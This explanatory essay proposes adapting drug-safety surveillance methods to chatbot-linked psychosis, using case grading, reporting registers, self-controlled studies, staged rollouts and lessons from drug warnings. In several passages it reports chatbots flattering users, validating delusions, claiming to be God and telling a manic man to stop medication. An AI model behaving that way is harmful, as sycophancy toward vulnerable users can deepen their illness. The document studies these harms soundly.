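Drug regulators also face many weak reports and harms that nobody reports, so they combine methods. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* (Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues, 2026) lists the main American methods for psychiatric drugs. The FDA collects reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers, and its Sentinel programme searches insurance claims and health records. Reports are quick and cheap to collect, so they can raise a suspicion early. Searching records is slower but can test the suspicion. Even with both methods, it is hard to tell a psychiatric drug's side effects from symptoms of the illness it treats.

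No country appears to run anything similar for chatbots. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that clinicians see the patients but not how the model works, developers see the conversations but lack clinical training, and regulators can act but have no signal to act on. They propose a loop in which clinicians detect cases, a reporting channel pools them, researchers and developers work out what went wrong and fix it, and regulators check the fix. Dohnány and colleagues want companies to monitor chatbots after release, including those not intended for clinical use.

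### Step one: agree on what counts as a case

Hospitals can't combine their counts unless they define a case the same way, and so far they have no shared definition. The Vanderbilt researchers acknowledge that nobody has clinically validated their rating system. The two clinicians who first read each Human Line Project account agreed only 71% of the time on whether it described delusions. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that people already use "AI psychosis" for mania without psychosis, for emotional dependence and even for ordinary software errors. They suggest settling on a definition through a Delphi process, in which experts answer questionnaires in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts would include people who have been through such an episode.

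Vaccine researchers address this problem with the Brighton Collaboration definitions, which grade each suspected case from level 1 (most certain) to level 5 (not a case), as *Applicability of selected Brighton Collaboration case definitions in low-resource settings* explains. Counting less certain cases includes more of the real ones but also more false ones. A researcher can count only level 1 cases, then add levels 2 and 3 and see whether the conclusion changes.

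The same approach can grade the exposure. *Neonatal death*, a Brighton guideline for studying vaccination in pregnancy, reserves its top level for a vaccination that a health worker recorded with the date and lot number. Its lowest level accepts the woman's own report. A version for chatbots might look like this:

| Level | Psychosis | Chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A psychiatrist examined the person and recorded delusions or hallucinations | A full log with times, model version and settings |
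| 2 | Another clinician recorded them | Part of a log, or the company's record of when the account was active |
| 3 | The person or a relative describes a fixed false belief | The person or a relative remembers the use |
| 4 | Someone reported psychosis with too little detail to judge | Someone reported use without dates or a product |
| 5 | An examination found no psychosis | Records show no use in the period |

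Ms. A would be at or near level 1 in both columns. The 28 Vanderbilt patients would be at level 1 for psychosis but mostly at level 3 for chatbot use, because the raters had only clinicians' notes of what patients had told them. Most of the Human Line accounts would reach level 3 at best in either column. A combined grade would hide that hospitals have good evidence of illness and poor evidence of exposure.

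The case definition should leave out the cause, and clinicians should apply it to everyone with psychosis, whether or not they used a chatbot. In the Addis Ababa study that tested the Brighton definitions, three doctors looked for 11 conditions in patients with or without a COVID-19 vaccination and found 203 cases in a year. If doctors searched harder for psychosis among chatbot users than among other patients, users would seem to fall ill more often even if they did not.

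*Digital Adverse Events* proposes a much broader category that covers unintended negative outcomes "temporally associated with interaction with digital systems". These include psychosis, emotional dependence, social withdrawal and excessive trust in a chatbot's answers. It sorts events by type of symptom, presumed mechanism, severity, the user's vulnerability and features of the system, without making assumptions about cause. The broad category is useful for collecting reports, since a form limited to psychosis would miss an anxious patient who seeks reassurance all day. But it is poorly suited to counting, because one total would combine people who trust a chatbot too much with people who lost touch with reality.

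Each report also needs a minimum set of facts:

| Fact | Reason for recording it |
|---|---|
| Product, model version and dates | Two versions with the same name can behave differently |
| Hours of use and time of day | Researchers can compare heavy periods with light ones |
| Memory settings and custom instructions | Earlier conversations may shape later replies |
| Earlier illness and family history | Separates a relapse from a first episode |
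| Sleep before and during heavy use | May show whether sleeplessness came first |
| Drugs, alcohol and medication | These are often the strongest rival causes |
| Log: full, partial or none | Sets the level of certainty for the exposure |

Olisaeloka and colleagues would also ask whether chatbot use clusters around insomnia, intoxication or acute stress. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) adds solitary use as a possible risk factor.

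The Human Line Project's form for relatives has a question about which product the person used, but none about the version, the hours of use or the person's sleep. Only 64 of the 185 accounts gave a usable length of chatbot use. The form has to record "no" and "unknown" separately, as Morrin and colleagues did when they coded a feature as "explicitly absent" or "not mentioned". Otherwise a patient whose drug use nobody asked about will look like one who took no drugs.

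### Step two: collect reports and compare them

*Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register where health professionals, users and relatives can report harm from chatbots, as they can for drugs. Au Yeung and colleagues propose adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme and having developers offer their own reporting forms for users and families.

Such a register would not count the people who use each product. Drug-safety centres have the same gap, and partly work around it with *disproportionality analysis*, which tests whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

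proportional reporting ratio = (share of the product's reports that mention the harm) ÷ (share of all other products' reports that mention it)

Suppose a register holds 100 reports on one chatbot app, 30 of which mention delusions, and 1,000 reports on all other apps, 100 of which do. The shares are 30% and 10%, so the ratio is 3. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* lists common criteria for a signal: at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how poorly chance explains the difference) of at least 4, and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. The invented app meets them all, with a chi-squared of about 35 and an interval from 2.1 to 4.3.

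This is a good reason to investigate the app, but it does not mean that its users are three times as likely to become deluded. The ratio would be 3 whether the app had 100,000 users or 100 million. It can also change while the number of delusions stays the same. If the company fixed a billing fault that had caused 40 of the app's 70 other complaints, 30 of the remaining 60 reports would mention delusions, and the ratio would rise to 5.

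A drug register compares each drug with thousands of unrelated ones. If a register covered only chatbots, and all of them caused delusions equally often, every ratio would be close to 1 and the harm would go undetected. The register would therefore need to include other products that people use alone at night, such as games and social media. One dominant product can also distort the comparison. ChatGPT accounted for 68% of the Human Line accounts, so a small app in that collection would be compared mostly with ChatGPT.

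*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* says that many published studies wrongly use disproportionality ratios to infer causes, calculate incidence or rank products by risk. The method works best for rare reactions whose usual cause is a drug. Psychosis has many causes, so a signal about it needs more checking than one about a distinctive skin reaction.

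Publicity can distort any of these numbers. According to *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, New Zealand's drug-safety centre received an average of six reports a month about a generic antidepressant before the press covered it. The average was about 26 after newspaper stories and 79 during four months of television coverage. Some patients may have felt worse because they expected to (the nocebo effect), and others may have reported complaints they already had.

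The effect of news coverage on the ratio depends on what the coverage is about. Suppose a programme about the invented app prompts 50 more people to report old delusions. Then 80 of its 150 reports mention delusions, and the ratio rises from 3 to 5.3. If the programme is instead about chatbots in general and triples the delusion reports for every app, the ratio falls from 3 to 2.25, because delusions are now more common in reports about the other apps too. Analysts therefore need to look at reports by month and mark the dates of major stories.

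News can also change exposure. *Health Scares* cites the case of a British local newspaper whose negative coverage of the MMR vaccine coincided with a fall of almost 14% in vaccination in its area. If stories about chatbots led vulnerable people to stop using them, the remaining users would be healthier on average, and later rates of harm would fall even if the products stayed the same.

### Step three: look for cases without waiting for reports

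In active surveillance, researchers choose a set of clinics and record every case that arrives. *Establishing a Multicenter Active Adverse Events Following Immunization Sentinel Surveillance Network* describes a network in India, where 22 hospitals used standard forms and the Brighton definitions. The network began with paper forms, partly because some hospitals had little digital infrastructure, so a system like this can start without advanced software.

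A chatbot version would ask every new psychiatric patient the same few questions about chatbot use. If each of 22 hospitals served 250,000 people, the network would see about 1,460 new psychotic disorders a year at the rate in the general population. It would also need comparison patients. Suppose 60 of 500 patients with a first psychosis had used a chatbot for more than two hours a day before their first symptom, compared with 40 of 500 patients of the same age and sex with broken bones. The odds of heavy use would be about 1.6 times as high among the patients with psychosis. Hospital notes alone can't support this comparison, because surgeons don't record how often patients use chatbots.

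Psychiatrists already have some questions to choose from. In *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026) group them under AI use, why patients use it, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. But they designed AWARE for teaching and interviewing and have not validated it. They also advise clinicians to adjust the depth of questioning to the patient, which is sensible in a consultation but unsuitable for surveillance. If clinicians question deluded patients more closely than anxious ones, they will find more chatbot use among the deluded patients, even if both groups use chatbots equally.

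Interviews rely on memory, which can be unreliable, especially in someone who has just been psychotic. With the patient's consent, researchers could link health records to usage data from the chatbot company or from the phone's screen-time log. The log shows how long the person used each app on that phone, but not what anyone wrote. Requiring consent would bias the sample, because patients who believe that someone is watching them are unlikely to share this data.

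### Comparing people with themselves

At the rate in the general population, a study would have to follow about 750,000 users for a year to observe 200 new psychotic disorders. The *self-controlled case series* needs only the 200 people who fell ill. Farrington introduced this method in 1995 to study vaccines, and it became widely known through research on MMR and autism, according to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*.

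With this method, researchers study people who have had both the exposure and the illness, and check whether the illness tended to begin during periods of exposure. As with any self-controlled design, lasting traits such as genes can't explain the result.

Suppose researchers find 200 people who had a first psychiatric admission during a year of observation and also had a spell of heavy chatbot use that year. The heavy-use windows make up 5% of the observed time, or about 18 days per person. If heavy use made no difference, about 10 of the 200 admissions would fall in those windows. In fact, 20 do. Whitaker, Weldeselassie and Farrington (2026), in *Delayed Exposures and Pre‐Exposure Periods in Self‐Controlled Case Series Studies*, give the formula for the simplest case:

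rate ratio = (cases in exposed time ÷ cases in other time) × (other time ÷ exposed time)

The rate ratio here is (20 ÷ 180) × (95 ÷ 5), or about 2.1, so people were admitted at about twice their usual rate while using the chatbot heavily. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for chance, runs from 1.3 to 3.4 because only 20 admissions fell in the windows of heavy use.

Early illness could produce the same ratio of 2.1 even if the chatbot were harmless. Suppose 10 admissions fell in heavy-use windows by coincidence, and another 10 patients had started talking to the chatbot all night because they were already becoming psychotic. The count would again be 20. A ratio of 2.1 is just above the threshold of 2 that some courts use, so even a small bias could change the outcome of a case.

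A *pre-exposure window* helps if researchers can find out when symptoms began. They mark off a period before each spell of heavy use, say 18 days, and treat it as neither exposed nor ordinary time. They also date each case from its first symptom instead of the admission. Suppose that 8 of the 20 patients turn out to have had symptoms in the 18 days before their heavy use began, and that the other patients' dates stay in the same kind of period:

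| Period | Share of time | Cases by admission | Cases by first symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | 5% | 20 | 12 |
| 18 days before heavy use | 5% | 10 | 18 |
| All other time | 90% | 170 | 170 |

The rate ratio falls to about 1.3 for heavy use and is 1.9 for the days just before it. A high rate just before heavy use suggests that illness is leading to use. Most of the correction comes from the better dates. Treating the days before heavy use as a separate window keeps the eight early cases from inflating the rate in ordinary time.

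Researchers already use such windows. *Respiratory tract infection and risk of bleeding in oral anticoagulant users* set aside the seven days before each patient saw a doctor about an infection. Seven days would be much too short for psychosis, whose early signs can last more than a year. A one-year window would require several years of observation, and ChatGPT has existed for only four years.

A pre-exposure window can also introduce bias. Whitaker and colleagues give the example of a harmless vaccine that doctors do not give to a child who has just been ill. If they postpone it by ten days, the ordinary analysis correctly gives a ratio of 1, and adding the window lowers it to 0.89. If they cancel it, the ordinary analysis gives 1.13, and the window restores the ratio to 1. An admission that stops someone from using a chatbot resembles the cancelled vaccination, so researchers should publish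 results with and without the window.

The method works poorly for two groups. People who talk to a chatbot for hours every day of the year have no ordinary period for comparison. People who die by suicide cannot be observed afterward, but *Core Concepts*, an introduction to these designs, explains that observation should continue after the outcome. Statisticians have developed modified versions for deaths, but these work only in certain circumstances.

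### Step four: what the company would do

A chatbot company can sample conversations from people who never seek treatment, which a hospital network cannot do, and it could have clinicians check the software that looks for signs of illness. The clinicians would need a simple way to estimate how common a problem could still be when they find no cases. If a problem affects a share p of people, the chance that none of n people picked at random has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on the rate of about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*.

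| People checked without finding a case | Rate that could still be true |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

In the earlier invented example, software flagged 472,000 of 800 million users, and 15% of those flagged were real cases. Clinicians could estimate that share by reading the conversations of a random thousand flagged users. Finding out how many cases the software missed is much harder. If they read the conversations of 30,000 unflagged users and found nobody ill, the rate among unflagged users could still be 1 in 10,000, or about 80,000 people. The software might be catching nearly all real cases or fewer than half.

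Reviewers should sample people rather than single messages, because answers that look fine individually can do harm when repeated. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training who leads a research group on AI and mental health at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a patient who asks ChatGPT about the same ache 20 times a day. Each answer is appropriately reassuring, he says in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, but the repetition could make her anxiety worse.

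*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) asks companies to give independent researchers and health authorities anonymised records of harmful events and of borderline cases that did not end in harm. The borderline cases could show what separates people who recover from those who don't. It also asks companies to publish the results of their safety experiments, whatever the outcome.

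In a *staged rollout*, a company would give a new model to a random group of users first and compare them with users still on the old one. Because assignment is random, early illness can't explain a difference between the groups. Companies already release software this way. OpenAI first tried its overly flattering April 2025 update on a small number of users, who liked it, but the trial didn't include a measure of harm.

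A small first stage could miss a large rise in psychotic disorders. If 100,000 people used a new model for a week and none developed a psychotic disorder, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000 a week, about six times the general rate. A trial would need about 4.6 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate within one week. No university could run a trial that large, but the two groups together would be only about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

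The company would still not know who had gone into hospital, but it could compare the groups on things it can see, such as hours of late-night use or the share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania. About 2.4 million people per group would be enough to detect a rise in that share from 0.07% to 0.077%. The new model might change how openly people describe their symptoms, so clinicians should review a sample from both groups without knowing which model each person used.

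Outside auditors can test products without any user's data. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had software play 30 kinds of vulnerable user in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and scored the replies on 13 kinds of risk. Worrying behaviour was widespread, though less common in newer models. It built up over the course of a conversation, and stepping in early reduced it. Such an audit can compare products before release, but it can't count injuries. Au Yeung and colleagues want regulators to give third parties a legal right to audit companies. That right could extend to checking how a company samples its logs and calculates its error rates.

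### What is harder than with drugs

A chatbot can change overnight under the same name, unlike a tablet from a given batch, which stays the same and can be traced by its lot number. Ms. A's two admissions were three months apart, and ChatGPT was running a different model each time. Companies could solve much of this problem by recording the exact version and settings with every conversation and keeping a public list of changes. Dates alone would not be enough to identify the version during a staged rollout, when two people can have different versions on the same day.

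The system could also be too slow to keep up with new models. If one in seven of the 1,460 new patients in the invented hospital network had had a spell of heavy use, the network would need about a year to collect 200 people for a self-controlled study. By then, the model most of them had used might be gone. The results would still be useful if they concerned something that persists across versions, such as long sessions at night or a memory of past conversations.

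People also use several chatbots, so someone whose account one company restricts can continue the conversation on another service. The first company's data will then show only that the user stopped, which could be mistaken for recovery. Drug registers have a similar problem with patients who use two pharmacies. National prescription records can sometimes fill that gap, but no equivalent record covers chatbots.

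Chat logs are the most informative data and also the most private. The Stanford-led study of delusional conversations covered by Futurism had logs from 19 people. A prescription record shows that someone took an antidepressant, but a chat log may contain things they told no one else, as well as details about relatives who never agreed to take part. Researchers could reduce the intrusion by analyzing the logs inside a secure system and taking out only counts, such as hours of use per night or the number of times the chatbot endorsed a belief.

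### Research under way

Østergaard has proposed three tracks of research, according to Aarhus University. In the first, clinicians would publish case reports with their patients' consent. In the second, researchers would interview people who became deluded while using a chatbot, to develop ideas about how the delusions arose. In the third, experiments would measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity as they talk to chatbots. The three tracks would improve the case definition and help explain the mechanism, but none would measure how often such cases occur.

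The UCSF project comes closer to surveillance because it links conversations to medical records. López González describes it in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* as a joint study with Stanford University that will compare patients' logs with their mental health history and treatment. By autumn 2026 the team was inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to send in their logs. Sarma wants to know, for example, whether people use different words or write more when depressed or manic. His group is also developing a questionnaire on problematic use. It asks whether people can still complete tasks without a chatbot and whether they prefer its company to that of family and friends.

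Dated logs and treatment records that begin before the first symptoms could help show whether heavy use was a symptom, a trigger or something that worsened an illness that was already developing. The study can't show how common each of these is among users in general, because everyone in it is already a psychiatric patient.

Sarma suggests that if the team finds markers that predict a crisis, companies could use them to restrict access or, for children, to alert parents. Such a marker would need a second test outside the clinic, where psychosis is much rarer. Suppose it detects 90% of people with psychosis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a clinic where one patient in five has psychosis, 96% of the people it flags would have it. Among users of whom one in 10,000 has psychosis, fewer than 1% of the people it flags would have it.

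## How much evidence should a safety measure require?

The evidence a safety measure needs depends on how much harm the measure would do if the suspicion behind it were false. A marker that is wrong about 99 of every 100 people it flags can still be useful if a company responds by suggesting a break, because a false alarm takes only a few seconds of the user's time. If the company responds by closing the account, the same marker will do far more harm than good.

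A simple rule captures this. A measure is worth taking when:

probability that the harm is real × harm the measure would prevent > cost of the measure

A safety measure is worth taking if the probability that the chatbot causes the harm is at least the measure's total downsides divided by the harm it would prevent. The downsides include expense, annoyance, benefits that users lose, and any new harm the measure brings. The harm prevented is only the part that the measure would remove if the chatbot does cause the harm.

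Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and, if chatbots can cause psychosis, leads to 10,000 extra first episodes a year. Suppose also that avoiding one episode is worth $200,000 in treatment, lost earnings and suffering. These inputs and those in the table are invented.

| Measure | Episodes prevented a year, if the harm is real | Value of preventing them | Yearly cost | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
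| Show a break reminder late at night | 500 | $100 million | $10 million (10 cents of annoyance per user) | 10% |
| Undo an update that made the chatbot more flattering | 1,000 | $200 million | $30 million (30 cents of lost quality per user) | 15% |
| Bar everyone under 25 | 5,000 | $1 billion | $800 million ($40 of lost help for each of 20 million people) | 80% |

Suppose doctors have published several case reports, but nobody has compared users with non-users. A reasonable starting probability is 37%, the share of Venning's unsupported drug anecdotes that researchers later confirmed. At that probability, the reminder has an expected benefit of $37 million and costs $10 million. Undoing the update has an expected benefit of $74 million and costs $30 million. The ban has an expected benefit of $370 million and costs $800 million. The case reports therefore justify the reminder and undoing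 the update, but not the ban. Raising the probability to 80%, where the ban's expected benefit would equal its cost, would probably take a good comparison of users with non-users.

The reminder also has to work. At 37%, it would need to prevent at least 136 episodes a year to be worthwhile, and nobody has shown that break reminders prevent any.

Reversible measures need less evidence because a mistake lasts only until someone corrects it. If a study found after a year that the chatbot did no harm, the company could drop the reminder, having wasted $10 million, but a student barred from the chatbot would already have lost a year's use of it. Undoing an update is especially easy because the earlier version already exists. OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering GPT-4o update within days, long before anyone could have shown that it made people ill.

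Crisis referrals need little evidence for the same reason break reminders do. A notice with a helpline number does very little harm to a user flagged by mistake.

The rule is a simplification, because the harm could be large, small or absent. A fuller calculation would multiply each possible size of the harm by its probability and add up the results. The downsides of a safety measure are also easy to underestimate, as regulators discovered with a drug for smokers.

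### Varenicline

Varenicline, sold in the United States as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. The FDA approved it in May 2006 after trials in 4,690 patients showed no sign of a suicide risk. Reports of suicidal thoughts and aggressive behaviour followed, and the agency issued a first notice in November 2007 and a public advisory in February 2008. In July 2009 it required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. According to FDA (2016), case reports led to that warning, and the agency at the same time ordered the manufacturers to run a large trial.

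The reports had an obvious alternative explanation. Davies and Thomas (2016) point out in *The Food and Drug Administration and varenicline* that smokers are on average poorer, sicker and more likely to have mental health problems than other people. Giving up cigarettes can also make people agitated or depressed, with or without a drug.

Two studies published in 2011 compared about 25,000 patients on varenicline with similar patients on nicotine replacement. Neither found more psychiatric admissions, but the results could not rule out an increase of nearly half in one study and a doubling in the other. The FDA kept the boxed warning, even after a 2013 British study of 119,546 patients found no evidence of more self-harm.

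The trial that the FDA had ordered, known as EAGLES, enrolled 8,144 smokers and reported in 2016. About half had a psychiatric diagnosis.

| Result | Varenicline | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Significant psychiatric side effects, no diagnosis | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| Significant psychiatric side effects, with a diagnosis | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Stayed off cigarettes in weeks 9 to 24, no diagnosis | 25% | 11% |
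| Stayed off cigarettes in weeks 9 to 24, with a diagnosis | 18% | 8% |

The trial did not show that varenicline was harmless for people with a diagnosis. Each group had about 1,000 of them, so a gap of 2.7 percentage points is at the edge of what chance could produce. But even if the gap was real, 1,000 such patients would have had 27 more side effects, mostly brief and not serious, and 100 more would have stayed off cigarettes. The FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016 and kept a less prominent one. The Hospitalist reports that ten of the agency's advisers had voted to remove the box, four to change it and five to keep it.

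Acting early had done considerable harm. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* (Desai, Good and colleagues, 2019) found that in the American veterans' health system, the number of patients taking varenicline each quarter fell by 68.7%, from 32,581 to 10,182, in the year after the 2008 advisory. Most of the harm therefore came before the boxed warning. Prescriptions in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, fell by 38%. The veterans' system had also issued its own warnings, and Congress had held a hearing on the system's use of what the hearing's title called a "Suicide-Inducing Drug".

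Desai and colleagues estimate that if varenicline use among veterans had stayed at its 2008 level, 411,712 more veterans would have received the drug by 2016 and 20,544 more would have quit smoking. They estimate that the drop in use may have led to 454 deaths. They admit that the death estimate may seem speculative, since a British study with two years of follow-up found no difference in deaths between people on varenicline and people on nicotine replacement.

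The trial allows a rough estimate of how many side effects the warnings prevented. Suppose half of those 411,712 veterans had a psychiatric diagnosis and would have used nicotine patches instead of varenicline. Among trial participants with a diagnosis, side effects were 2.4 percentage points less common with patches, so the warnings would have spared about 5,000 veterans a side effect, usually a temporary one. That benefit is too small to justify more than 20,000 people continuing to smoke.

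The boxed warning on varenicline had much the same effect as a restriction and was slow to undo, although warnings seem mild and reversible because they only give people information. Use among veterans had risen again by late 2018, but was still 42% below its peak. *Utilization of varenicline among Kansas Medicaid enrollees* found no significant change in the trend in use after the FDA removed the boxed warning.

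### The antidepressant warning

The American warning about antidepressants and young people rests on much stronger evidence, though individual stories helped start the inquiry. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants the FDA to remove the warning, traces it to a 2002 British television documentary about the antidepressant paroxetine. The FDA then asked paroxetine's manufacturer, and later the makers of other antidepressants, for their trial data.

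FDA's *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications* reports that in 24 short trials with more than 4,400 patients, 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo. None of the patients died by suicide. In October 2004 the agency ordered a boxed warning that doctors should weigh this risk against the need for treatment and watch patients closely. It later extended the warning to adults under 25. Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* reports that reviewers had found five additional cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour per thousand adults aged 18 to 24.

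The Cato Institute says the data on young people were not statistically significant. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* quotes a pooled relative risk of 1.95, with a confidence interval of 1.28 to 2.98, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. The drugs therefore very likely caused some suicidal thinking in these trials. People mainly disagree about how much harm the warning does.

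In *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) found 34 studies of what followed the warnings and kept the 11 with the strongest designs. The one study that measured monitoring found no evidence that doctors watched patients more closely. Several found that young people received less mental health care, and drug poisonings and suicide deaths then rose. In *Antidepressant labels meant to prevent harm did the opposite*, Soumerai and Koppel cite evidence that young people's visits to doctors for depression fell by 30% to 40%. They estimate that there were almost 6,000 more suicide deaths between 2005 and 2010 than if the earlier downward trend had continued.

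Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, call the evidence against the warning weak. One influential study blamed the warning for a rise in youth suicides between 2003 and 2004, although the FDA didn't order the boxed warning until October 2004, a year after a milder advisory. Another study linked suicide attempts to a fall in prescriptions of less than one percentage point, and counted poisonings with psychiatric drugs as attempts. Spielmans and colleagues also note that most of the original trials excluded actively suicidal patients and gave participants frequent attention, so the absence of suicides in those trials may not hold for ordinary patients.

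The evidence for the warning comes from randomised trials, while the evidence against it comes from national trends, which many other things can influence. Soumerai and Koppel answer that several changes happened suddenly and together, which makes coincidence unlikely. This argument is fair for the fall in treatment, which came soon after the warnings, but weaker for the deaths. The estimate of 6,000 deaths depends on the old trend continuing for years, and nobody can check whether it would have.

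Going by the trial figures, the warning would have prevented about 2,000 cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the first months for every 100,000 young people it kept off antidepressants. Trials of up to four months can't show how many of those 100,000 would later be harmed by untreated depression. So even near-certainty about a drug's risk may not show whether a warning does more good than harm.

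The FDA has defended the warning in a reply that the Cato Institute quotes. If a patient gets worse soon after starting treatment, a doctor who doesn't know about the risk may raise the dose. The agency wants the doctor to consider that the drug may be responsible. This is sensible, but a warning to doctors also reaches frightened parents. Similarly, a notice that chatbots can worsen psychosis might help a psychiatrist ask better questions but lead some patients to hide their chatbot use.

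### GLP-1 drugs

Regulators were more restrained with GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity and include Ozempic and Wegovy. In July 2023 the European Medicines Agency began a review after Iceland's regulator passed on reports of suicidal thoughts and self-injury. The agency said that it was analysing about 150 such reports, and that patients had taken the two main drugs for a combined total of more than 20 million years (EMA, 2023).

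At the global suicide rate of 9 per 100,000, about 1,800 people would die by suicide over 20 million person-years, and many more would have suicidal thoughts. The 150 reports were therefore no evidence of an excess, but they weren't reassuring either, because nobody knew what share of cases doctors and patients had reported.

The agency left the drugs on sale and their labels unchanged while it investigated. Nine months later, EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 8-11 April 2024* (2024) reported that the evidence did not support a causal link. If the risk had been real, European patients would have gone nine months without a warning on the label. It apparently wasn't, so the agency avoided a scare like the one over varenicline, though news of the review may have led some patients to stop treatment.

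The American review took longer. An initial look at the trials found no link, but the estimate was very uncertain because each trial had so few cases. FDA (2026) therefore pooled 91 trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts, suicidal behaviour or psychosis. It also compared 1.16 million people starting a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million starting another type of diabetes drug, and found no increase in self-harm. Everyone in that comparison had diabetes, so the groups were more alike than users and non-users would have been. Researchers could use this design to compare new users of two different chatbots.

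In January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from three GLP-1 drugs for weight loss. The drugs had carried the warning since their approval because of experience with older weight-loss medicines. Drugs containing semaglutide had carried it when sold for obesity but not when sold for diabetes.

Australia's regulator, the TGA, did the opposite and aligned its suicide warnings across the whole class. According to the Australian Medical Association's *TGA safety warning on weight-loss drugs*, the TGA's advisers had found too little evidence of an association but wanted the labels to be consistent. The FDA also cited consistency when it removed the warning. Neither regulator had found that the drugs raised the risk, so they differ mainly in how much harm they expect from an unnecessary warning.

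### Precaution, choice and regulation

People who disagree about chatbots are often defending measures that impose very different burdens. Østergaard wants people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious, and that advice doesn't require a precise estimate of the risk. *Chatbots are ‘constantly validating everything’ even when you’re suicidal* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as saying it is "obvious" that a chatbot's habit of validating beliefs is a problem for someone with a delusion. He considers that mechanism decisive, together with the patients in the Danish records whose delusions worsened.

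Suppose a patient with bipolar disorder has a 30% chance of relapse this year, and there is a 50% chance that long nightly conversations with a chatbot would raise it to 33%. The expected increase is 1.5 percentage points. Many patients would stop talking to a chatbot after midnight to avoid that increase, but fewer would give up using one at work. The psychiatrist Thomas Insel told Gioino that nobody knows how much chatbots have helped people, and that most people who could be in mental health care are not. Advice to avoid chatbots altogether could therefore deprive some patients of their only support.

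Masley puts the freedom of ordinary users first. He wants to be able to ask a chatbot to play God, and he got ChatGPT to claim that it was God. He and his friends sometimes laugh at online "affirmation videos", one of which tells its listeners for 20 minutes that they are gods. He would find it disrespectful if YouTube banned such a video to protect his mental health. He treats the size of the user base as decisive, because it makes some delusions inevitable and means that any restriction would burden a billion people.

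This is a good argument against bans and against making chatbots refuse strange requests, but a weak one against making them less flattering by default, because an adult could still ask for role-play. It also depends on users being able to judge what is good for them, an ability that psychosis impairs. Masley himself wants deluded people to get therapy, medication and help avoiding products that might harm them, a position close to Østergaard's.

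In *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait*, Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, calls for legislation now. He asks Congress for stricter standards for minors, mandatory reports of serious incidents, and the crisis referrals that the association requested in its letters to lawmakers. He also wants chatbots to disclose that they are machines and to stay free of advertising when minors use them for mental health support. His main evidence is a survey in which one in five teenagers and young adults turned to chatbots for something like mental health support. The survey measures how common this use is and doesn't show how often it causes harm. It is enough to justify a helpline notice, which has little downside, but a rule against ever suggesting that a user may be depressed needs more evidence, because it could delay treatment for people who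 don't recognise their own illness.

JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, acknowledges that there is little population-level evidence that chatbots cause harm, but concludes that the extreme harms some users have experienced warrant a law. It relies partly on the history of social media, where it thinks voluntary commitments mostly failed and a lack of public data delayed action. The commission wants laws to target design features instead of content, and the legislature to review the laws' effects after passing them. Such a review matters because JCOTS concedes that the available policies are untested.

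OpenAI has responded to the cases largely by trying to improve its models' replies. It emphasises evidence from its own testing, such as the 65% cut in inadequate replies it reported in October 2025. Better replies are easy to justify under the rule, since they take little away from other users. But nobody has shown how many illnesses or deaths a 65% cut prevents, so the cut isn't a reason to stop counting them. Adam Chekroud, a Yale psychiatry professor who runs a mental health company, doubts that a single helpline notice is enough. He wants chatbots to assess over several messages whether a user is in a "destructive mental spiral" and needs a human clinician.

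### When one transcript is enough

Some people would reject this whole calculation. They would say it is plainly wrong for a chatbot to tell a man in a manic episode not to take his medication, however many other users it served well that week. We judge professionals this way. A hospital would not excuse a psychiatrist who encouraged a patient's suicide, even if the psychiatrist had given thousands of good consultations.

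This objection is correct about what a single transcript can prove. We can call such a reply a fault without showing that it made the patient ill. A company that waited for an estimate of relative risk before trying to fix the fault would be using uncertainty about whether such replies cause illness as an excuse to ignore a fault it already knows about.

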